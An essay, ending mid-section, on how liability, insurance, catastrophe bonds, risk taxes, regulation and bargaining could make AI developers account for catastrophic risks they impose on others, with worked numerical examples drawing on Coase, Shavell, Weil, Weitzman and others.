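# Whether cooperation can extend beyond markets to manage shared risks from powerful technology

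## What markets coordinate and what they leave out

People, companies and governments cooperate beyond markets when they act together to secure something that buying and selling does not supply, often protection from a shared danger. A company that develops a hazardous technology deals with customers, suppliers and investors, who all agree to the terms. Most of the people who would suffer from a serious accident have no such agreement with the company, because it doesn't need their consent. Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens have long posed this problem, and artificial intelligence (AI) now does too. Trade already lets billions of strangers work together. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether those strangers can also manage the risks they share, and have found only partial answers.

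In *The Company of Strangers*, the economist Paul Seabright (2010) starts from how odd it is that trade works at all. Buying a shirt depends on the work of people across the world the buyer will never meet, yet humans evolved in small bands for whom meeting strangers could easily turn violent. Seabright calls the ability that makes modern trade possible "tunnel vision." In a review in *American Scientist* (2005), Karl Sigmund explains it as the capacity to do one's own part in a large enterprise without knowing, or much caring, how the whole turns out. For example, a cotton farmer needs to know the price of cotton but can ignore the shirt it will become.

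In *Keeping Company with Seabright* (2012), Geoffrey Brennan says the average person in Britain is roughly sixteen times better off than in 1700. Like Adam Smith, he credits specialisation, which increases as markets grow. But specialisation also makes buyers depend on people they cannot watch. When nineteenth-century households stopped baking their own bread, some sellers replaced flour with chalk. Seabright asks how creatures with our past came to trust strangers at all. Brennan is less sure that the problem is dealing with strangers, since a trader can ask what a stranger's own community thinks of him. On both accounts, trade depends on reputation and institutions as well as prices.

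Narrow focus also has a drawback, because if everyone minds one part of the enterprise, nobody is responsible for a danger that doesn't belong to any particular part.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision or trade, such as smoke drifting from a factory over neighbouring houses. A public good, such as a flood warning, benefits everyone once somebody provides it, whether or not they paid, and one person's use leaves no less for others. It is also hard to keep people out of a commons, such as an open fishery, but there each use leaves less for the next person. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Scholars disagree about how much damage free riding does, and *Free Riding and Collective Action* distinguishes two claims. The one in Paul Samuelson's work and most textbooks is that people will supply too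 little of any public good. A stronger one, associated with Mancur Olson, is that they will not supply some public goods at all.

Discussions of remedies often confuse three ways of dealing with a problem like the factory smoke. If the neighbours pay the owner to fit a filter, that is market exchange, a voluntary trade in which each side acts for its own gain. If the state makes the owner liable for the damage, requires insurance against it or taxes each tonne of smoke, that is a market-based incentive. The owner still chooses how much to burn, but a public authority has changed what the choice costs. If a zoning law keeps factories out of the district, or all the factory owners in a valley pledge to burn cleaner coal, that is non-market coordination, which relies on shared rules, pledges, public funding, law or treaty instead of individual trades. People sometimes call a smoke tax a market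 solution because it works through prices, but a public authority has to impose it because market exchange would not produce it.

### Five developers and a safeguard

A small example shows why good intentions and mutual benefit may not be enough. Suppose five companies develop the same risky technology, and each can spend 10 on a safeguard. Each safeguard reduces a danger common to all five and is worth 4 to every company, including the one that pays, so it creates 20 of value in total. A company that acts alone pays 10, gets back 4, and loses 6. If all five act, each pays 10, receives 4 from each of the five safeguards, and comes out 10 ahead.

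The table gives one company's net result, according to how many of the other four act.

| Others who act | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company acts | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| The company does not act | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

In every column, the company is better off by 6 if it does nothing. All five companies face the same payoffs, so all five do nothing and end with 0, although each could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

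In an assurance game, each company prefers to cooperate provided that the others do. If acting still costs 10 but the safeguards work only as a complete set, each company receives 20 when all five are in place and nothing otherwise. A company that expects the other four to act gains 10 by joining them and 0 by holding back. If it expects even one of them to hold back, it expects to lose 10 by acting. The task is therefore to convince every company that the rest will act. Such reassurance does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company certain that the other four will act still gains more by holding back (16) than by joining them (10). Much of the disagreement about whether rivals can restrain themselves is about which of these two games they are in.

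The figures count only the five companies. If each safeguard also protects a billion other people, its total value is far above 20, but the company that pays for it receives none of the extra value, so the table doesn't change. For it to change, something would have to make the outsiders' interest affect the company's own gains or losses.

### Coase and the private bargain

Ronald Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that, under some conditions, a private deal can resolve a harm such as factory smoke. The usual advice at the time was to make the factory owner liable for the smoke, tax him or move him elsewhere. Coase objected that sparing the neighbours also harms the factory, so the aim should be to avoid the greater loss.

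Coase's central example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. The crop sells at $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year, and a third raises the loss to 6. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 a year in compensation. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut from three to two, so a rancher who keeps the third steer gives up that $3. Either way, he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than his other costs plus $3. The herd is therefore the same size under either law, and only the payments differ.

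George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. Dozens of versions exist, and Steven Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, states one he regards as logically valid. If the parties are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources will go to an efficient use however the law first distributes the rights. A use is efficient if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The further claim that the outcome is the same whoever starts with the rights needs stronger assumptions about people's preferences. It also requires that lack of money does not stop anyone from expressing what they value.

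Coase had little faith in costless bargaining. According to Medema, he used it as a convenient fiction against the tax theorists of his day, and a year before his 1960 article he had noted that large numbers of parties could make negotiation too expensive. The 1960 article lists what a real bargain takes: finding the other parties, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it. The law must also first establish who holds which right, since nobody can buy or sell a right that has no owner. Coase thought economists overrated regulation, but he allowed that it might well do better than bargaining for a smoke nuisance, which harms so many people that dealing with each one would cost too much.

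Private bargaining becomes harder as the number of parties grows. *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) describes laboratory tests from 1982 in which groups of two or three people bargained as the theorem predicts. It also reports Libecap and Wiggins's finding that, among oil companies drawing on a common field, four or five could negotiate an agreement. Ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and more than twelve could not agree at all. Unclear rights also hinder bargaining, even when there are few parties. Deryugina, Moore and Tol found that disputes over whether the polluter was entitled to pollute were a major reason why cases ended in court instead of a bargain.

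A technology that endangers billions of people meets none of these conditions. People have not agreed where a developer's freedom to build ends and the public's freedom from a small chance of disaster begins, so there is no settled right to trade. If the developer holds the right, billions of people would have to raise the money to buy restraint, and each could leave that to the others. If the public holds it, the developer needs consent from billions of people, any of whom can refuse. Coase's rancher and farmer could measure the damage in tons of crops, but experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The farmer could also fence his land for $9 a year, so he would never pay more than that to prevent the damage. By definition, no one who bears a collective risk can remove it alone.

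Markets also leave out people not yet born, who cannot pay, consent or sue. A bargain among living people might satisfy everyone who signed it and still leave the largest loss to future generations. Courts and taxes can substitute for some of the missing bargains, but they work through public decisions rather than markets.

### Could AI agents do the bargaining?

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier thinks the cost of bargaining may soon stop being an obstacle. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. He proposes that everyone have a software agent that uses their preferences to negotiate with other agents in a fraction of a second. The agent of a family with an asthmatic child would post a price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a delivery company's agent would compare that price with the cost of another route. Ten thousand residents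 near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and set a joint price for extra pollution.

In a programme thesis for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, Alex Obadia (2026) argues that AI is collapsing the transaction costs Coase described. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more guarded. They expect AI agents to make searching and contracting cheaper, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to read, and they treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

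Krier addresses holdouts, people who demand an absurd sum because a deal needs their consent. Homeowners facing a developer could join a bargaining club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software makes one offer to all. Krier argues that members gain nothing by overstating their minimum, since everyone receives the same clearing price. That seems right for most members but doubtful for the owner with the highest minimum, because if everyone must consent at a single price, that owner's figure sets it. Krier would also charge people who persistently overstate their minimums, and make a coalition that blocks a project compensate those harmed by the veto.

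Free riding can persist even when bargaining is free. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) point out that people first decide whether to take part in a voluntary agreement, and only those who do then bargain. In their model of a public good, the results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one.

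Even if each of the five developers had a perfect agent and negotiation cost nothing, some could still gain by staying out of an agreement. Two developers negotiating together would agree to do nothing, because a safeguard costs 10 and is worth only 8 to the pair. Three would agree to act, because each safeguard is worth 12 to them, and each developer would gain 2. A fourth would then gain 12 from the three safeguards by staying out but only 6 by joining, so it stays out, and so does the fifth. The five together gain 30, when they could have gained 50 if all had joined. Each would rather be one of the two outsiders, and faster negotiation does not settle who has to be inside. It is also possible that nobody joins.

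A contract that takes effect only if all five companies sign would persuade each to sign if they could all commit to it, because each would be choosing between 10 and nothing. But if one refuses, the other four still gain 6 each by going ahead without it, so the refuser has reason to think they will. Software that could bind its owners irrevocably to the all-or-nothing contract would be a real advance on human negotiators, though one stubborn or mistaken refusal would then leave all five with nothing.

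Later formal work reaches a similar conclusion. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that bargaining is efficient with two parties, but that when more than two can choose whether to take part, in some cases people strategically stay away and too little of the public good is provided. Such bargains can still leave people better off than no bargain, as the 30 in the example does. In the experiments in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, groups of human subjects fell short of full efficiency, though by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted. An AI agent that faithfully pursues its user's interest might be less generous than these subjects. Dixit and Olson's own remedy is a form of coercion, and Krier's scheme also needs someone with the power to impose the charge and the compulsory compensation that restrain holdouts.

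Lower costs cannot solve the separate problem of absent parties. An agent learns what its user wants by dealing with that user, but future people have left no record to learn from. Someone could appoint a trustee for them, but choosing the trustee and deciding how much weight to give the unborn are political decisions. Krier leaves the starting distribution of rights to existing law and democratic politics. He acknowledges that this distribution affects the outcome, since a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the cash.

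Krier also sets a limit on bargaining. A person who means to release a pathogen is not someone to bargain with, and Krier writes of a discovery that would let a single actor threaten civilisation, "This is not an externality to be bargained over!" Preventing such things is the state's job. It is less clear how the limit applies to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Such a company is an ordinary market participant that does not want a disaster and can be bargained with, yet its work may carry a risk as large as those Krier excludes. If the limit depends on the size of the risk, easier bargaining can deal with truck fumes and noisy neighbours, while the gravest risks stay with governments, which have no state above them and are tempted to free ride on one another.

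## Liability, insurance and taxes on risk

A public authority can get a company to take account of people it will never bargain with by putting a price on the harm it may do them. Liability sets that price after an accident, when a court orders the company to pay. Insurance turns that price into a regular premium, and a tax can charge for the danger itself, whether or not an accident follows. For a very large harm, how well these methods work depends on whether anyone can pay for it and whether anyone can measure it beforehand.

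### The judgment-proof problem

In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2008) describes two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

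Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is x + p(x)·H, the spending on care plus the expected harm. Strict liability makes the company pay both, so a company that minimises its own costs also minimises society's. It adds precautions until the last dollar of care reduces the expected harm by just one dollar. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only how much harm the accident did, whereas under negligence it must also work out the right level of care. If it gets this right, the company will choose that level, because it then owes no damages.

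Suppose a company can spend $5 billion on precautions that lower the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 2% to 1%. The precautions cut the expected harm from $20 billion to $10 billion, which saves society twice what they cost. A company that had to pay for the whole harm would take them.

Few companies could pay such a sum. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when the party at fault cannot pay in full, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. A company in this position minimises x + p(x)·min(H, A), where A is its assets and min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. If the company in the example has assets of $100 billion, spending $5 billion on care reduces its expected payment by only $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), so it does not spend the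 money.

The table gives the expected costs in billions of dollars.

| Who bears the cost | Without the care | With the care |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 20 | 15 |
| The company, under strict liability | 2 | 6 |
| The company, under negligence | 2 | 5 |

Under strict liability, the company would need $500 billion in assets before the care paid for itself. Under negligence it would need $250 billion, because taking care eliminates its 2% chance of having to pay rather than halving it. Shavell proved the general result that a company begins to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. But under negligence a careful company pays nothing for the $10 billion of expected harm that remains, so even a very rich company may expand a dangerous activity too far.

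Lack of assets also affects whether a company takes up an activity at all. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose at most $100 million. The developer in the table would go ahead with a project that earned it $3 billion, because its own expected cost is $2 billion, even though the project costs society at least $15 billion.

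Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it larger does not increase what the company would pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in an essay in Noema that a company whose AI killed a million people would go bankrupt and have no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, so the company's expected payment for it is zero.

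Some proposals try to put more wealth at stake. A court can hold a parent company or shareholders liable along with the company itself. Shavell thinks this helps to the extent that they have assets and can control what the company does. A reader of Weil's proposals suggested sharing liability among programmers, operators and companies. Weil replied that this would raise the largest harm that courts could compensate by less than tenfold. A fivefold increase would be enough in the example above if the people who paid could also make the company take care, but it would do little about a harm of $10 trillion.

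A government could also bar companies with few assets from risky activities. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule keeps out the companies with the least reason to be careful, but also some whose work is worth more than the harm it is likely to cause. For that reason, the best minimum in his model is always lower than the possible harm. A rule that admitted only AI developers with $500 billion in assets would also leave the field to a few giant companies.

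### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts sometimes fail to identify whoever caused a harm. If they succeed only half the time, they can restore the proper incentive by doubling the damages when they do. Shavell explains the general rule: if the harm is H and the chance of having to pay is q, damages of H/q make the expected payment equal to H. Doubling the damages has no effect on a company that already cannot pay the original amount. But the same reasoning could justify charging for a catastrophe at another time, while the company is still solvent and the courts are still functioning.

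Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation, to make AI developers pay for uninsurable risks in cases where they are still able to pay. If an AI system caused an accident small enough for its developer to compensate the victims, but the same failing could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add the expected cost of that catastrophe to the damages.

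If small accidents of a related kind are ten times as likely as the trillion-dollar harm, their probability is 20% without the care and 10% with it. A punitive award of $100 billion for each small accident then costs the company an expected $20 billion if it is careless and $10 billion if it is careful. Taking care now saves the company an expected $10 billion, the same as it saves society, so the company spends the $5 billion that care costs.

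The example works because the small accidents are common enough. If they were only as likely as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the company could not pay that any more than it could pay the original liability. For an award to be both large enough and payable, the small accidents must be more likely than the catastrophe by a factor of at least the harm divided by the company's assets, which is ten in this example. Weil concedes that his framework "wouldn't work very well" where warning accidents are rare, or where the people in charge expect them to be rare.

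The company might also find a cheaper way to avoid the award. Suppose that for $1 billion it could halve the small accidents without affecting the chance of catastrophe. That would save it the same $10 billion, so it would have no reason to buy the better precaution. To prevent this, Weil would make the award depend heavily on how far precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. A court would need good technical evidence to judge that. A company would also have a strong motive to hide a minor accident that could lead to a $100 billion award.

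American law is also an obstacle. In his summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless conduct, and that no court has based them on harms that did not occur. He also wants strict liability for some AI harms, because under negligence victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and not building the system does not count as one. Courts could extend strict liability by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, but Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change the rules on punitive damages. A statute could also set the rules before the first case, so companies would not have to guess what judges will decide.

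Even with a suitable statute, the court would have to estimate the probability and cost of a catastrophe that had not happened. The proposal therefore resembles a tax on risk that the court collects only after a smaller accident. This lets the judge examine an actual failure, but a company may cause a catastrophe without having a smaller accident first.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can charge for a risk before anything goes wrong. But companies that cannot pay for the harm they may do have little reason to insure against it. If a person who has $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that such a person will buy no cover unless they dislike risk, and may not buy it even then. Governments therefore often make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

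Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $100 to them without insurance, but $500 in lower premiums with it.

This depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has a safety device, but it is harder to tell how well the plant trains its operators. If the premium doesn't reflect the training, an insured plant has much less reason to pay for it. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. The utility might have paid for extra inspections to protect its own $200 million, but once insured it has less to lose and may skip them. When insurers cannot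 observe care at all, full compulsory cover leads the insured to take no care, and a minimum asset requirement may be the better rule.

Both difficulties apply to AI developers. The developer in the running example would buy the $5 billion of care only if it had more than $400 billion of cover, priced by an insurer that could tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk. With $50 billion of cover, the care would save the company about $1.5 billion. An insurer that sold many such policies would itself become judgment-proof, so the original problem would recur with the insurer. Insurers also usually estimate risks from past claims, and nobody has claims data on AI catastrophes.

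Weil still favours an insurance requirement that grows with a system's dangerous capabilities, partly because a developer that underrates the danger would have to persuade an insurer before it could train or deploy the system, and the insurer gains nothing from being first to market. An insurer can provide this check even if its policy covers only a fraction of the possible harm, as long as it has enough of its own money at stake to investigate properly. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February in which Weil would present such an insurance requirement together with strict liability and punitive damages.

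### The nuclear pool

The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cover accidents at nuclear power plants. At first the Act combined private insurance with a government promise to pay for losses above it, up to a limit. In 1975 Congress added a pool paid for by all the reactor operators, which gradually replaced the government's promise. Since January 2024, the operator of each large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. With about 95 reactors in the pool and a small surcharge for legal costs, the insurance and the pool total roughly $16 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would decide what to do about any losses above it. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

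The arrangement gives victims a fund that doesn't depend on the wealth of one operator. It also gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others, because they all share the bill. But it gives an operator less reason to be careful than the size of the pool suggests. An operator that causes a $100 billion accident pays the same $158 million per reactor as the others and bears the loss of its own plant. Victims or taxpayers bear the losses above the cap.

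Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards the nuclear scheme as a successful precedent and recommends a similar one for AI. Developers of frontier models would bear strict liability for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be capped and would fall on the developer alone, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies to sue. Insurance would be mandatory. Besides paying claims, Trout expects insurers to model how accidents could happen, monitor developers, advise on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation, since they would lose money if regulation failed. He does not offer this as a substitute for regulation; nuclear operators also need a licence from a public safety authority to run a reactor.

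An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear industry's. Five frontier developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the nuclear pool's second layer, and the total would still cover less than 2% of a trillion-dollar harm. If the accident showed that a widely used technique was unsafe, or turned the public against AI, every member could also be in trouble just when its contribution fell due. The scheme could still pay for serious accidents below that scale, and make rivals share safety information they would otherwise withhold.

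### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Most existing insurance policies have no terms specific to AI, so they may cover AI losses unintentionally. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, through a combination of developers' liability policies and the policies businesses buy for their own losses. Insurers may therefore carry a good deal of AI risk for which they have charged no premium.

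Some insurers moved to exclude AI risks from their policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that excluded AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Berkley had drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies, covering any use of AI. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026.

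Other insurers began to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla started offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected and causes a loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in San Francisco the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This is close to what Trout hopes for, because customers must show how their systems behave to get cover. But these policies deal with chatbots that give wrong answers and agents that make costly mistakes, not the catastrophic risk of the companies that build the underlying models. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, or 0.03% of a trillion dollars, and that one person familiar with the policy thought the true amount was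 much lower.

The two developments are compatible. An insurer that excludes AI from a general policy can sell separate cover at a price that reflects the risk, much as happened with cyberattacks. The gap remains where no insurer will offer cover at any price. A company facing an exclusion may stop the activity, but it can also carry on uninsured if the law does not require insurance.

### Catastrophe bonds

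Insurers already pass some of their largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. A trustee holds the investors' money. If a specified disaster occurs, some or all of that money pays for the losses. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest that compensates them for the risk. Because the money is set aside from the start, the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise for losses up to the bond's face value.

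*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that society-wide AI accidents might lead to a market in catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If AI developers had to issue these bonds, the interest would act like an insurance premium. On a $10 billion bond, investors would want at least $200 million a year for a 2% chance of losing everything and $100 million for a 1% chance. Halving the risk would therefore save the developer $100 million a year, and anyone could tell from the interest rate how safe investors thought the developer was.

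The catastrophe bond market is still small compared with the harm an AI catastrophe could cause. Investors held a little over $50 billion in catastrophe bonds of all kinds in 2025, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. They like these bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the rest of their investments. An AI catastrophe might well bring down stock markets too, so investors would want much more interest or would stay away. Bond prices also cannot reflect the risk of extinction, because no investor would be alive to use the higher return.

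The bond must also define the event that triggers payment. A simple trigger, such as the number of hours a service is down, allows quick payment but may not reflect the actual losses. Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, as an example of this mismatch. With AI, the most serious accident may also be one that nobody thought to put in the contract.

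### The case for market governance

Tomei and colleagues argue more broadly that markets can encourage safety through insurance and three other mechanisms. Independent auditors can certify a system, large buyers can set standards for what they purchase, and investors can examine a company's risks before they fund it. These mechanisms have a practical advantage over regulation because the people who apply them have their own money at stake and do not need to wait for a law. They think standard disclosures about AI systems, perhaps with government help, would make the mechanisms work better, but they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

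Tomei and colleagues express a buyer's or investor's decision as a formula, E − λσ, where E is the expected return, σ measures how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose that one AI system offers an expected gain of $10 million with σ at $4 million, and a more reliable one offers $9 million with σ at $1 million. A buyer whose λ is 0.5 values the first at $8 million and the second at $8.5 million, and so chooses the reliable one. That gives developers a commercial reason to invest in reliability. Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low in a boom, so enthusiasm can weaken this incentive. If λ falls to 0.2, the buyer values the riskier system at $9.2 million and the reliable one at $8.8 million, and chooses the riskier one.

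Some evidence from commercial property suggests that insurance can change behaviour. When insurers raised premiums for buildings exposed to natural disasters, owners fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better terms. Cyber insurers likewise reduce premiums for customers with good security and refuse those without it. Tomei and colleagues also report that AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to pay for any loss, to keep sales up. Markets have therefore started to deal with AI risk where the person at risk is also the buyer.

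The owner who fits a new roof is protecting his own building. In the formula, E counts only the buyer's private returns, and Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that it includes harm to others only if someone explicitly adds it. A bank choosing between two AI systems will check whether they give its customers bad advice. It has little reason to ask whether the developer's next model might help someone release a pathogen, because the bank would bear almost none of that loss and could not prevent it by switching supplier. Audits and disclosure can still help with such a risk by giving courts, tax authorities and regulators information they now lack. But the market won't respond to outsiders' losses until some rule makes those losses matter to the company.

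### A tax on risk

A government can charge for expected harm directly. In the running example, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $20 billion without the care and $10 billion with it, so the developer would spend $5 billion on care to save $10 billion in tax. It needs enough money to pay the tax but does not need a trillion dollars. Shavell notes that this is an advantage of taxes over liability when companies may cause more harm than they can pay for. The developer also pays tax on the risk that remains after it has taken care, so it will give up a project that is worth less than its total cost to society.

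But to set the tax, the state must know how likely the harm is and how much the care reduces it. If officials put the chance at a quarter of its true value, the company would save only $2.5 billion by taking care, and would choose not to. In this example, the tax works as long as the official estimate is at least half the true one. For AI catastrophes, expert estimates differ by much more than a factor of two. A flat tax on every large model would avoid the need to assess each company, but a developer would pay the same amount however safe its model was, so the tax would give it no reason to make the model safer. Shavell adds that taxes cost more to run in one respect, because a tax authority must assess everyone, while courts have to act only when harm occurs.

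The state could instead set a fixed limit. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches when the authority does not know exactly what it costs companies to comply. A tax fixes the price of each unit of hazard and lets companies decide how many units to remove, while a limit fixes the number removed, whatever the cost.

In the simplest version of Weitzman's comparison, each further unit of reduction costs more than the one before, and C measures how steeply this marginal cost rises. Each further unit also brings less benefit than the one before, and B measures how steeply the marginal benefit falls. The authority's estimate of marginal cost is right on average but has a variance of σ². The expected advantage of the tax over the limit is then

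σ²(C − B) / (2C²).

If this is positive, the tax does better. If it is negative, the limit does.

Suppose the authority aims for 100 units of reduction, where it expects the last unit to cost $50 million and be worth $50 million. Let C be 2, so that marginal cost rises by $2 million per unit. Actual costs are equally likely to be $12 million per unit higher or lower than expected, so σ² is 144. When costs turn out higher, a limit still produces 100 units. Under a tax of $50 million per unit, companies stop at 94 units, where the marginal cost is $50 million.

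B determines which of these is closer to the ideal. If B is 1, the extra cost and the benefit balance at 96 units, which is the ideal. The tax misses it by 2 units and the limit misses it by 4. The loss from a miss is half of (B + C) times the miss squared, which gives $6 million for the tax and $24 million for the limit. The tax is better by $18 million, which matches the formula. If B is 10, each unit given up is much more valuable than the last, and the ideal is 99. The tax then misses by 5 units and the limit misses by 1. The losses are $150 million and $6 million, so the limit is better by $144 million. When costs turn out lower than expected, the errors are in the opposite direction and the losses are the same.

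Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't enter the formula if it is unrelated to uncertainty about the costs. Companies respond to their own costs, so a tax lets them use what they know about them. But neither a tax nor a limit makes companies respond to what the authority doesn't know about the damage.

For carbon dioxide, one year's emissions add only a little to a large stock in the atmosphere, so each extra tonne does nearly the same damage. B is therefore small, and many economists have used Weitzman's argument to support a carbon tax. Near the edge of a catastrophe, B is very large, because slightly too little safety may bring disaster, while slightly too much only costs money. A tax is then a poor choice, because the authority cannot be sure how much safety companies will provide in response. A limit holds the hazard at the level the authority chose and leaves companies to bear the uncertainty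 about costs.

This argument depends on knowing roughly where the edge lies. If nobody knows, the expected damage rises more gradually across the range where the edge might be, and the case for a limit weakens. A limit must also apply to something an inspector can measure. For AI, that might be the computing power used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. As their methods improved, developers could build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and the limit would no longer cap the danger. A government can combine a limit that rules out the worst outcomes with a tax that discourages risk below the limit.

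### When regulation does better than liability

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and direct safety rules. Liability is better where companies know more about their risks than the authorities do. Regulation is better where companies could not pay for the harm, or where victims might never sue. The fourth consideration, administrative cost, usually favours liability because courts act only after an accident. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* similarly suggests that the tort system may be cheaper for very unlikely events, since writing and enforcing regulations is slow and expensive.

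Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out how the first three interact. A company's own cost is now x + p(x)·q·min(H, A), where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident. Anything that lowers q or A reduces the company's care. The regulator can require a minimum level of care regardless of q and A, but cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it must set one standard for all. The best single standard suits a company of average danger, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability if q or A is low enough, or if the companies are similar enough in how dangerous they are.

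For catastrophic risk from AI, developers' assets would fall far short of the harm, and after the worst disasters nobody could sue, both of which strongly favour regulation. There are also only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could examine each one instead of applying a single standard to all. The main consideration against regulation is that a developer knows its own systems better than any official does, and in a new field a regulator may require the wrong precautions. Shavell also considers a case where the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies don't. If the companies underestimate the danger, regulation can correct an error that liability would leave in place, because liability influences a company only through what the company itself expects.

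In Shavell's model, combining liability with regulation is usually best as long as liability still has some effect. The regulator can then set a lower minimum safety standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. But when assets or the chance of a suit are very low, liability no longer makes any company exceed the minimum, so regulation alone does just as well. A frontier developer may be in both positions, with liability giving it good reason to prevent a $1 billion accident but almost none to prevent one that causes many times more damage than the company could pay for.

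Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should lead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Weil has a point, because a company that obeys every safety rule owes nothing for the danger that remains and so, as Shavell recognised, has too much reason to engage in the activity. If a regulator ordered the developer in the example to spend the $5 billion on care, the public would still bear $10 billion of expected harm. Someone would have to charge the developer for that harm, or decide on the public's behalf whether the project was worth it.

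## How competition weakens restraint

Being careful costs a developer money. If the developer has rivals, being careful can also make it fall behind them, and a company that falls behind may lose most of the profit it was hoping for. Competition can therefore weaken any reasons a company already has for caution, including those created by liability and taxes.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster,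 whatever precautions the losers took.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

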